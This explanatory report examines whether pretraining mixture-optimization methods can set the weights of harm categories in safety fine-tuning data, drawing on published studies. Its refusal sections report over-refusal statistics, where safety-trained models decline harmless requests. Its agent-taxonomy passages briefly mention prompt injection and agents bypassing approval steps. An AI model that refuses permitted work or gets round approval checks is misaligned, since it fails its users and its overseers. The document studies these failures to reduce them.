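# Choosing the weights of harm categories in safety fine-tuning data with pretraining mixture-optimization methods

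## Harm categories, safety fine-tuning and mixture weights

Data mixing is the choice of how much of each kind of text to include in a large language model's training data. Developers used to make this choice by trial and error or rules of thumb, but in recent years researchers have built methods to calculate the proportions for pretraining, where the data run to trillions of words. Developers face the same kind of choice later, on a far smaller scale, when they assemble the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They must decide, for example, how many should concern fraud, how many cyber-attacks and how many self-harm.

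Nobody appears to have published a study on learning weights for individual harm categories. The closest experiments treat all safety data as one block, alongside maths, code or helpfulness data, and choose only the size of that block. The case for applying pretraining mixture-optimization methods to harm categories therefore depends on whether the methods' assumptions still hold in fine-tuning.

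### Pretraining and post-training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns from a very large collection of text to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer certain ones. Post-training is further training that teaches it to do both. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three techniques that modern post-training typically combines.

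Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce those responses by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate model to score the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scorer assigns them rewards, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human judgments or, in the variant that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, a fixed rule that checks the answer.

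Safety fine-tuning is post-training, by any of these techniques, on examples or rewards that teach a model to decline or handle harmful requests and to avoid harmful actions. It is usually a small part of a model's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the complete pipeline for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the supervised fine-tuning set had about 2.27 million prompts, of which 89,642, just under 4%, concerned safety. The preference set had 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them on safety. The reinforcement learning set covered maths, coding, instruction following and chat, but had no separate safety domain. Research datasets are smaller still. The default fine-tuning mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026)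 has 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both work by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^{L}$. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is log 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

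Developers compute loss on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training. This requires no judge, and every token contributes a measurement, so loss is a steady signal that is easy to obtain. Much of the work on pretraining mixtures depends on having such a signal.

### Harm categories and two error rates

A harm category is a class in a safety taxonomy. It covers one kind of harmful request, or one kind of harmful action by an agent (a model that acts through software tools). *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons that includes categories for defamation, privacy violation, sexual content and types of crime.

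Developers test a model's safety in a category by sending it requests and checking what it does. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful test requests or scenarios in which the model does the harmful thing. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model declines. Over-refusal test sets tend to use harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) cites a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). Other language models usually judge the responses. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), three judge models vote on whether a response is harmful, and only one of them decides whether it is a refusal.

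The two rates need to be read together, since a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on growing numbers of safety examples whose responses consisted only of a refusal. As the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, compliance with harmful requests, already low, fell from 2 or 3% to 1% or less. Compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 48% to 16% on one test. The form of the responses also mattered. When they gave only the reason for declining, without the refusal itself, compliance with the same harmless requests stayed above 70% up to 1,024 examples.

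One remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data and tune the balance by hand. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests three amounts of safety data with five amounts of over-refusal data, measures safety and over-refusal for each of the 15 combinations, and settles on 1,200 examples of each kind. A grid search over five settings for each of eight harm categories would require 390,625 combinations, which is the usual reason to look for a more efficient method.

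### Mixture weights and the two baselines

A domain is any group of training data that receives its own weight, such as a source or topic in pretraining. In this report, each domain is a harm category. The mixture weights are the shares of the training examples or tokens that come from each domain. For n domains, they form a list $w = (w_1,\dots,w_n)$ of nonnegative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. It is a line segment for two domains and a triangle for three. For eight domains it has seven dimensions, because any seven weights determine the eighth.

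In their survey of the field, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write the problem in a form equivalent to

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\; L_{\text{val}}(\theta(w))$$

Here θ(w) stands for the parameters of a model after training on the mixture w, and L_val is its loss on held-out data. Evaluating a single w exactly means training a model on it, and doing that hundreds of times at full pretraining scale would take too much compute. The methods avoid this by searching with small proxy models, fitting a formula that predicts the result from the weights, or changing the weights while the model trains.

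Two simple rules for setting weights require no search. Proportional weights give each domain its share of the available data, so every example comes up equally often. Uniform weights give every domain the same share, regardless of its size. Chen and colleagues note that both remain strong baselines, partly because they behave predictably across set-ups. Temperature-based sampling interpolates between the two by raising each proportional weight to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the weights proportional, and a very large T makes them nearly uniform.

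Pham and colleagues come nearest to comparing proportional and equal weights on harm categories. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples plus a few safety examples from a pool of 2,483, which they drew either at random, giving proportional weights on average, or equally from each category. A reward model scored the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 4. Without any safety data, the score was 2.37. With 150 safety examples, it was 1.32 for equal drawing and 1.48 for random drawing. With 500 examples both scored 0.64, and with 1,000 the scores were 0.53 and 0.57. The split between categories made some difference when examples were very scarce, but the number of examples mattered far more. Both splits follow fixed rules, and a learned split might do better than either.

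### An invented example

The following dataset and its figures are invented. A developer has 4,000 safety examples in eight harm categories and mixes them into 36,000 general examples. The general share stays fixed at 90%, so the developer chooses only how to divide the remaining 10% among the categories. The weights in the table are shares of that safety part. Training consists of 40,000 draws, 4,000 of them from the safety part. "Passes" means the average number of times each example in a category is drawn during training. Under proportional weights, it is one for every category.

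| Harm category (invented data) | Examples available | Proportional weight | Uniform weight | Draws under uniform weights | Passes under uniform weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 1,200 | 30.0% | 12.5% | 500 | 0.42 |
| Cyber-attack | 900 | 22.5% | 12.5% | 500 | 0.56 |
| Privacy | 700 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 500 | 0.71 |
| Harassment | 500 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 500 | 1.00 |
| Illegal goods | 300 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 500 | 1.67 |
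| Self-harm | 200 | 5.0% | 12.5% | 500 | 2.50 |
| Dangerous biology and chemistry | 120 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 500 | 4.17 |
| Sabotage of physical systems | 80 | 2.0% | 12.5% | 500 | 6.25 |
| Total | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 4,000 | 1.00 |

For testing, the developer has 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts in each category, 800 in all.

Proportional weights follow the number of examples in each category, which mostly reflects how easy the examples were to collect. Fraud gets fifteen times the weight of sabotage, though nobody thinks it is fifteen times as hard to learn or fifteen times as bad. Uniform weights correct this, but they leave at least 700 fraud examples unused and repeat each sabotage example about six times. A temperature of 2 would give intermediate weights of 21% for fraud and 5.4% for sabotage. None of these rules accounts for what the model already does well. A mixture-optimization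 method is meant to measure that and set the weights accordingly.

### The argument and its six premises

The case for using such a method on harm categories runs as follows.

1. The domains are well defined.
2. A cheap model ranks mixtures in the same order as the target model, the one that the developer will finally train.
3. The result responds to the weights regularly enough for a formula to fit it, or for an algorithm to follow it during training.
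4. The quantity that the method measures is the one that the developer wants to improve.
5. Noise in the measurements is small beside the effect of changing the weights.
6. Each domain has enough data to fill whatever weight the method gives it.

Therefore the method will find weights for the harm categories that beat the proportional and uniform baselines.

Some methods don't need all six premises. For example, an algorithm that adjusts the weights while the target model trains doesn't need a proxy model. But pretraining comes reasonably close to satisfying all six, and safety data may fall short on each.

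Pretraining domains usually follow the source of the text, so it is clear which documents came from Wikipedia, but harm categories can overlap. A request for help blackmailing a colleague with stolen medical records could count as fraud, privacy violation or harassment, so the labelling model that Pham and colleagues used could assign several categories to one example.

Small models have proved useful for ranking pretraining mixtures. Ettinger and colleagues chose the topic weights for their web text using proxies of only 30 million parameters, and 1-billion-parameter models trained on the result did better on 41 of 54 tasks than models trained on the natural mix. However, *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for harder skills such as maths and code. Safety fine-tuning also needs a model that can already follow instructions, and *FastMix*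 (2026) notes that models of around 10 million parameters are not available for post-training. But fine-tuning takes so little computation that the target model might serve as its own proxy. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives OpenAI's figures for its largest early models, in which supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 units of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining.

Pretraining loss changes smoothly enough with the mixture weights that researchers can fit simple formulas to it, but the response to safety data seems less smooth. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mixed randomly chosen safety examples into fine-tuning data for ordinary tasks and found inconsistent, sometimes negative effects. With 1% added safety data, the paper's selection method reduced the average success rate of attacks on one model to 13.70%, compared with 59.23% for random selection. Both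 methods used the same weight, so the weight alone cannot predict the result.

Held-out loss is the usual objective in pretraining, where it directly measures what the model is trained to do. In safety fine-tuning, the developer wants low rates of unsafe responses and over-refusals. Held-out loss measures these only indirectly, because a model can assign high probability to a reference refusal without reliably refusing. Measuring the rates directly can also mislead. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* shows fine-tuned models giving incoherent responses, for which the safety verdicts were unreliable.

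A pretraining loss averages over many tokens, which reduces noise, although Ettinger and colleagues found that differences between small models' benchmark scores were often too small to distinguish from noise. In the invented example, the unsafe rate for each category is measured on 50 prompts, so one changed response moves it by two percentage points.

Data supply is the most visible difference. Large web sources have enough data for almost any weight, and a developer can cap the use of a small pretraining source, as Ettinger and colleagues did by avoiding more than about four to seven repeats of any domain. Data can also be scarce in pretraining, and *TANDEM* (2026) tests data-abundant pretraining, data-restricted pretraining and fine-tuning separately. In the invented dataset, the sabotage category has only 80 examples, which run out at a weight of 2%. A higher weight requires repeating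 them or writing new ones.

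## Harm categories as domains, and how developers balance them by hand

A mixture-optimization method takes its domains as given. Every training example needs a domain label, and examples with different labels need to affect the model differently. Pretraining sources supply the labels, but when developers divide web text by topic, a classifier has to assign them, and some documents fit two topics. Ettinger and colleagues still got good results from topic weights, so the approach can work even when topics overlap. Harm categories are a harder case because policy writers define them to state what a model must not help with, and have no reason to make sure that each category affects the model differently.

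### Overlap and granularity

Suppose that the developer in the invented example files each request under one main category, and that 210 of the 700 privacy examples also involve fraud. Under uniform weights, fraud has a weight of 12.5%. But 30% of the privacy draws also teach the model about fraud, so its real exposure is 12.5% + 0.3 × 12.5%, or 16.25%. In general, the exposure of category i is

$$e_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\, w_j$$

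where $m_{ij}$ is the share of the examples filed under category j that also concern category i, and $m_{ii} = 1$.

A search that scores each mixture by its result can find a good mixture even when categories overlap, because it doesn't require an explanation of why the mixture is good. But when two categories hold nearly the same kind of example, only the sum of their weights affects the model. A split of 20% and 5% works as well as 5% and 20%, and the search returns one or the other by chance. A developer who reads these weights as a ranking of the two harms will draw the wrong conclusion.

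Listing an example under every category it fits creates a different distortion. With uniform weights, a blackmail request listed under fraud, privacy and harassment would appear about 2.13 times in training (0.42 + 0.71 + 1.00), five times as often as a request listed only under fraud.

How finely the developer divides the categories also matters. Splitting fraud into investment scams, fake invoices and identity theft makes ten categories, and uniform weights then give fraud 30% instead of 12.5%. Fraud's proportional weight stays the same, because the three parts still total 1,200 examples. No weighting method can correct an imbalance inside a domain, which is a problem when categories are coarse. A single weight for cyber-attack, for example, raises password theft and ransomware together, in whatever ratio the collection contains them.

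### A taxonomy with three labels per example

Overlap between categories is especially clear for agents. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a taxonomy of agent risks and a guard model (a model that checks another model's behaviour). It criticises earlier taxonomies for putting prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) and unauthorized access in one flat list. Prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is a result, so one incident can easily be both. Even *AgentDoG* treats unauthorized access as a real-world harm in one passage and as a form of agent behaviour in another.

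*AgentDoG* gives each unsafe trajectory (the full record of an agent's actions and observations) one label on each of three dimensions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), its successor from the same laboratory, keeps these dimensions and adds categories for newer kinds of agent.

| Dimension | Example | Categories in *AgentDoG* | Categories in *AgentDoG 1.5* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Risk source | Malicious instructions in a web page | 8 | 15 |
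| Failure mode | Spending money without confirmation | 14 | 21 |
| Real-world harm | Financial loss | 10 | 11 |
| Labels in total | | 32 | 47 |
| Possible combinations | | 1,120 | 3,465 |

The count of 14 failure modes depends on how finely they are divided. The table that defines them has 11 entries, one of which, improper tool use, covers four kinds of mistake: wrong parameters, choosing a malicious tool, using a harmless tool in the wrong context, and failing to check a tool's output. Counting those four separately gives 14. Under uniform weights, improper tool use would receive 9.1% of the data if counted as one category and 28.6% if counted as four.

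A developer could treat each of the 1,120 combinations as a domain, but this would leave very little data in each. The training set of *AgentDoG* has over 100,000 trajectories, or about 90 per combination if spread evenly. The final set in *AgentDoG 1.5* has only about 1,000, so most of its 3,465 combinations must be empty.

The alternative is to weight the three dimensions separately. To generate a trajectory, the pipeline in *AgentDoG* draws one risk source, one failure mode and one harm independently, and then constructs a task that fits all three. If the three lists of weights are a, b and c, a combination has the weight

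$$w_{ijk} = a_i\, b_j\, c_k$$

Each list must sum to one, so 29 of the 32 numbers in the lists can be chosen freely. Giving every combination its own weight would leave 1,119 free choices.

The saving depends on the best weight for a failure mode being the same whatever its source or consequence, which is unlikely to be true in every case. For example, an agent that trusts a corrupted tool output might need many examples involving payments and few involving a person's reputation. Some combinations also make little sense, and quality control can remove them. In *AgentDoG*, about 52% of the generated trajectories pass checks that include whether the content matches the labels. If the pass rate differs between categories, the final shares will differ from the ones the developer chose, so the developer needs to measure the weights again after filtering.

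Synthetic data start with a label, but collected data need someone to assign one, and models are poor at labelling agent trajectories. *AgentDoG 1.5* tests models on trajectories from its ATBench benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified the risk source in 33.6% of cases, the failure mode in 13.5% and the harm in 30.2%. A guard model with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task, reached 75.2%, 27.5% and 62.9%. Some of the errors probably reflect real ambiguity, because the benchmark accepts only one primary label per dimension even when two are defensible. Whatever the cause, if a labelling model puts most examples under the wrong failure mode, changing the weight on one failure mode will mostly change the share of examples that belong to others.

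Researchers also disagree on the categories. In *StepSafe* (2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues built a step-by-step guard model for agents partly from the trajectories in *AgentDoG*, which they relabelled along four dimensions with 12, 10, 10 and 8 categories. Weights learned under one paper's scheme would not translate directly to the other's, although many of the underlying examples are the same.

### Shared refusal

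Separate weights are useful only if training on one category does not fully carry over to the others. If an extra example from any category lowered the unsafe rate equally in all eight categories, the split among them would not matter.

Refusal seems to be a largely shared behaviour across harm categories. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each model's internal activations that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that proportional and equal sampling performed about equally well once they had 500 safety examples.

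Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many smaller features, suggest that refusal is less unified, with some refusal features common to many harm categories and others specific to one. The two findings could both be true if a model has a general mechanism for refusing but must first recognise the particular kind of harm. Category weights would then mainly affect recognition. They would matter most for harms the model does not already recognise, such as an order for chemicals that are dangerous only in combination, and hardly at all for an open request to help hurt someone. This is an inference from the internals of trained models, and confirming it would require fine-tuning runs with different category weights.

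Behaviours learned in training can also spread to situations where the developer does not want them. Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on some tasks that required an agent to ask the user for missing information. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to the reward to stop it. Refusal can spread in the same way, as it did in *Refuse without Refusal*, where compliance with harmless requests fell.

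Refusal is only part of what agents need to learn for safety. They also need to learn procedures, such as checking a tool's output before using it, where declining the task would not help. *AgentDoG* lists inaction, where an agent fails to act when it should, as a failure mode, so more training on refusal could reduce failures in some categories while increasing them in this one. Agent categories look like better candidates for separate weights than categories of harmful chat requests, because they call for more varied behaviours.

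### When the taxonomy changes

Safety taxonomies change often, so developers may have trouble keeping weights that work well. For example, *AgentDoG 1.5* adds categories for Codex, a coding agent, and OpenClaw, an agent that keeps information between sessions and can act without supervision. The new risks include malicious files in a code repository and ways to bypass an approval step.

*Olmix* (2026), a data-mixing framework from the Allen Institute for AI, addresses the same difficulty in pretraining, where developers keep adding, removing and revising datasets. Its answer is mixture reuse. The developer freezes the relative weights of the domains that have not changed, treats them as a single block, and searches only for the weight of the block and the weights of the affected domains. If one new category receives a weight β, each old weight becomes

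$$w_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\, w_i^{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the developer in the invented example starts from proportional weights and adds a ninth category with a weight of 10%. Fraud falls from 30% to 27% and cyber-attack from 22.5% to 20.25%, so the ratio between them stays at 4 to 3. The search then has one free weight instead of eight. This reduces the number of trial runs, which grows with the number of domains. *Olmix* reports that reusing the old ratios matched the performance of a full recomputation over five successive changes to a pretraining mixture, with 74% less compute.

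The method should work for harm categories when a new category has little to do with the existing ones, but it is less reliable when they overlap. A new identity theft category would teach the model much of what it previously learned from fraud and privacy examples, so the best ratio between fraud and, say, self-harm would probably change. The developer should then recompute the fraud and privacy weights too.

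A category's contents can also change while its name stays the same. *AgentDoG 1.5* keeps "unauthorized information disclosure" as a failure mode but, for coding agents, extends it to credential files, environment variables and logs, which it describes as strengthening an inherited category. Keeping the name helps when comparing results, but anyone reusing the category's old mixture weight would be using a weight chosen for different data.

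### Balancing by hand

In practice, developers set these proportions themselves, and they usually start from very uneven data. *SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is a library of 3,014 security cases in eight risk categories. The cases involve agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. Data exfiltration (getting private data out of a system) accounts for 51.4% of the cases and bias or manipulation for 24.4%, while the five smallest categories share 12.8%. Weighting categories by their number of cases would give data exfiltration more than half of the training. As in the invented dataset, the counts are a poor guide to danger, and only 56.6% of the cases record a successful attack.

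*AgentDoG 1.5* handles this kind of imbalance with what it calls soft balancing. Its developers count the examples for each label and each combination of labels, then remove some from the most common categories. They keep rare examples as long as the trajectory clearly supports the label. They argue that frequent patterns would otherwise dominate training and weaken the guard model's judgment of rare risks. They don't make the distribution strictly uniform because they also want the data to remain realistic and the labels reliable.

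They then select the roughly 1,000 examples whose effect on the model, estimated from gradients, best matches the desired behaviour of the guard, regardless of harm category. If examples of one harm tend to score higher than others, this selection can undo some of the earlier balancing.

The paper also uses safety data to fine-tune an agent directly, which is closer to the problem here than training a guard. To prevent excessive refusal, the training set combines 28,705 safety trajectories with 50,000 harmless ones, a ratio of roughly one to two. Fine-tuning on it lowered the harm score on one benchmark from 57.49% to 20.32%, but success on harmless tasks in another benchmark, AgentDyn, fell from 49.44% to 6.11%. Fine-tuning on harmless tool-use data alone reduced that success rate to 25.00%, so the safety data caused only part of the loss. Still, the ratio did not protect usefulness as intended,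 at least on that benchmark. The experiment compares filtered with unfiltered safety data and does not try other ratios or category shares.

Developers of guard models for chat face a similar question on a much larger scale. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) cut 1.9 million examples to 811,897. They aimed for a ratio of 5.5 to 4 to 0.5 between safe, unsafe and borderline cases, and ended with 55.43%, 39.06% and 5.51%. The unsafe examples were meant to give the model enough harmful content to learn from, the safe ones to limit over-refusal, and the borderline ones to teach the boundary. Within the unsafe examples, they sampled across nine risk types to keep common types from dominating and rare ones from disappearing. One of the nine is "Others", which shows that examples in a policy category need not share any content that a model could learn.

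When the labelling model disagreed with an example's original label, Liu and colleagues ran the model on it three more times and marked the example as borderline if the three verdicts were not unanimous. The borderline class therefore reflects the labelling model's uncertainty, and a different model would give a different set of borderline examples.

Their ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) test intent labels, written reasoning and further training on difficult examples, but none changes the safety ratio or the balance of risk types. The average F1 score, a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms, was 0.840 when the researchers attached written reasoning to half of all examples, and 0.860 when they attached it to every borderline example and half of the rest. The borderline share was the same in both runs, so, as in *DataRx*, the weights alone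 do not explain the difference.

Reflection fixed a proportion for safety as a whole. To make Beam, the company trained one model for agent tasks and another, the alignment teacher, for values and conversation, then merged their behaviour into a single model. Safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the mixture for the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning. They covered every harm category in the company's policy, with five harmful tasks for each harmless one, so harmful tasks made up about 4.2% of the mixture and harmless safety tasks about 0.8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the harmless tasks were there to counter over-refusal, but its account of the safety environment doesn't give a reason for the 5% or compare it with other values.

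Safety data made up a smaller share of supervised fine-tuning, at 1.62% of the examples and 0.18% of the tokens. The token share is presumably lower because refusals are short compared with long agent trajectories. Because the two shares differ by a factor of nine, a method that learns mixture weights has to specify whether the weights apply to examples or tokens. The choice could also matter between harm categories if one calls for a brief refusal and another for a long sequence of careful actions.

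The Beam results also show why a share that works well at one stage may be wrong for the finished model. During reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the two teachers then reversed much of this, lowering refusal by 4.4% and raising compliance by 9.9%. A developer who had adjusted the 5% share to get the best teacher might have ended up with a merged model that refused too little.

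Model size also had an effect. In early trials, Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or recipe. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The larger model could perhaps have been trained on a higher proportion of harmful tasks with the same amount of over-refusal. If so, the best mixture depends on model size, and one chosen with a smaller model may not be the best for a larger one.

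### No direct test

No published study appears to learn or fit mixture weights over harm categories. The practices above have sensible reasons behind them, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the balance between categories. It is therefore unknown whether soft balancing beats proportional or uniform weights, let alone whether an optimized mixture would beat soft balancing.

Some developers adjust their data according to a model's mistakes, which is part of what a mixture-optimization method would do. Reflection dropped reinforcement learning tasks that the model already handled reliably, so that training went to unsolved cases. Liu and colleagues gave extra training to examples that their guard model misjudged all three times, which raised the average F1 score from 0.860 to 0.864. Both procedures select individual examples by difficulty and change the category shares only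 as a by-product.

Gu and colleagues come closer because they group the errors by category. In each round, they look for categories in which the guard makes many errors or the dataset has few verified violations. Language models then write new tasks for those categories, each paired with a harmless version that differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. A reviewing model checks the tasks before they enter the dataset. Still, no formula determines how much effort each category should receive, and the procedure adds new examples instead of redistributing a fixed budget. The finished guard scored 53.0 on Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points), against 46.2 for a competing open guard. Gu and colleagues also used a new reward and a new training objective, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the category targeting.

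## Searching for weights with small proxy models

A developer can choose mixture weights by testing many mixtures on models small enough that each test takes little compute, estimating from the results how the weights affect performance, and using the mixture with the best predicted performance for the real training run. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this procedure that several later methods build on. Earlier methods such as DoReMi trained a single proxy model for a long time and adjusted the weights during training. RegMix instead uses many short runs, which can run in parallel.

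### The procedure

1. **Sample mixtures.** The developer draws many lists of weights at random, usually from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces nonnegative numbers that sum to one. RegMix centres the distribution on the proportional weights and varies its spread, so that some mixtures resemble the available data and others consist almost entirely of one domain.
2. **Train the swarm.** Each mixture gets its own proxy model. Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxies with 1 million parameters each, on 1 billion tokens from 17 domains of the Pile, a public text collection.
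3. **Fit a regression.** The developer measures every proxy and fits a function that predicts the result from the weights. In RegMix the result was the loss on held-out web text, and the better of two regressions combined many small decision trees.
4. **Optimize the prediction.** Predicting the results of a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. RegMix averages the 100 mixtures with the best predictions, which makes the choice less dependent on any single error in the regression.
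5. **Train the target model** on the chosen mixture.

The target model in the main experiment had 1 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens. It did better than 64 models of the same size trained on other mixtures, and training the entire swarm of proxy models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one such model.

The procedure relies on what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, which means that mixtures rank in the same order by loss for small and large models. A small model will have a much higher loss than a large one on any mixture, but this doesn't matter if the order is the same. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The regression fitted to the 1-million-parameter proxies predicted the order of the 64 large models with a correlation of 0.97. Adding proxies helped more than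 training them longer, since 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens gave better predictions than 128 trained on 0.8 billion.

Centring the swarm on the available data suits harm categories less well than pretraining, where a tiny source could never fill a large share of the corpus. In the invented dataset, sabotage has 2% of the examples, and RegMix's sampling would give it more than its uniform weight of 12.5% in only about one mixture in twenty. A swarm of a few dozen models would contain one or two with that much sabotage data, too few to show whether the extra data helps. A developer who suspects that the rare categories need more weight would do better to centre the swarm on uniform weights.

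### Proxy size and swarm size

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices in this procedure one at a time, because they varied across earlier methods and were often unexplained. Swarm sizes, for instance, ranged from 4 to 512. The main experiments divided web text into 24 topics and trained 1-billion-parameter target models on 100 billion tokens. Each model's score was its loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks in maths, code and common-sense questions.

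Proxies with 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as the target models did, with correlations of about 0.89 or higher. At 1 million parameters the correlation fell to 0.73, which Chen and colleagues consider too unreliable to guide decisions. The apparent conflict with RegMix may come from how the two papers count parameters. RegMix leaves out embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers), which make up much of a tiny model. Chen and colleagues found that the "1M" model in RegMix's public code has closer to 15 million parameters.

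They then varied the number of runs for sets of 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. With m domains, the formula they fit to each task has m + 1 unknown constants, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. Three times that number brought the error close to zero for all four sets, and they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs. Earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs needed would grow with the square of the number of domains.

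| Domains | Number of domains | Runs at 3(m + 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm categories in the invented dataset | 8 | 27 |
| Labels in *AgentDoG* | 32 | 99 |
| Combinations of labels in *AgentDoG* | 1,120 | 3,363 |
| Labels in *AgentDoG 1.5* | 47 | 144 |
| Combinations of labels in *AgentDoG 1.5* | 3,465 | 10,398 |

Twenty-seven runs are manageable, and 99 may be too. Weighting every combination of labels is impractical because, for *AgentDoG 1.5*, it would take about ten times as many runs as there are examples in the final training set. The figures for the two agent taxonomies are also extrapolations, because Chen and colleagues tested the rule on single lists of at most 24 weights, whereas an agent taxonomy has three lists of weights that each sum to one.

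The mixture with the best predicted result was not the best in practice. Any regression makes errors, and a search for its lowest value tends to find places where the errors are flattering. Chen and colleagues got better target models when they added a penalty for moving away from the proportional weights $w^0$, and minimized

$$\hat f(w) + \lambda \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{w_i^0}$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best value they tried was 0.05.

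For harm categories, this penalty favours those whose examples were easy to collect. In the invented dataset, the sum is 0.36 for uniform weights, so with λ at 0.05 the penalty is 0.018. If the developer were minimizing the average unsafe rate, uniform weights would have to beat proportional ones by more than 1.8 percentage points for the search to select them. The developer can avoid this bias by replacing $w^0$ with another starting point, such as uniform weights or a split based on how serious each harm is. Chen and colleagues tested a similar change when sampling the swarm, and found that a well-chosen centre did as well as the proportional weights while a poor one did clearly worse. They could draw on past pretraining experience to choose a good centre, but no comparable experience exists for harm categories.

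### Small proxies in fine-tuning

In pretraining, proxies use much less computation than the target because they are smaller and train on less data. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a proxy in *Olmix*, with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, uses about 1/1,100 as much as its target.

Proxy models save less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because a fine-tuning proxy must already follow instructions and so can't be as small. *FastMix* used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose a fine-tuning mixture for one with 7 billion. Training such a proxy takes about a fifth as much compute as training the target on the same amount of data.

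Its developers also advise caution with proxies below 0.5 billion parameters. On industrial data, they found that training at that size was unstable and gave very noisy weights, and they saw the same problem with RegMix. Yet far smaller models, including their own, have given good results in pretraining. Academic collections such as the Pile are cleaner than industrial data, which may explain part of the difference.

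Older evidence suggests that the mixture matters more for small models than for large ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested preference models, which score responses for reinforcement learning, on different training mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The larger models were less sensitive to the mix. If this holds for harm categories, the weights could have a clear optimum for a small proxy but almost none for the target model.

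Newer evidence from ordinary instruction data suggests the opposite. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (Zhang, Wang and Li, 2026) measured whether training on two examples together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. It tested 60 pairs of examples from different domains on each of three models. On average across the test tasks, no pair showed this benefit in the models with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, but 38 pairs did in the model with 8 billion. The pilot used only 40 training examples, and the smallest model came from another family and had a different kind of fine-tuning, so size may not be the only cause. Still, if only large models transfer skills between domains, a small proxy will undervalue any domain that mainly helps the others.

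These results do not directly contradict each other. The 2022 experiment varied the balance between two goals that partly conflict, while Zhang and colleagues studied skills that can support one another. Both situations apply to harm categories, because refusal carries over between them but too much of it raises the over-refusal rate. Neither result supports the assumption that category mixtures will rank in the same order on a small model as on a large one.

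A proxy can also differ from the target in what it learned during pretraining. Li, Liu and Xing, who study data mixing for supervised fine-tuning, doubt that the best weights carry over between models pretrained on different data. Their doubt is reasonable in safety work, because a model that already recognises scams needs a different amount of fraud data from one that doesn't.

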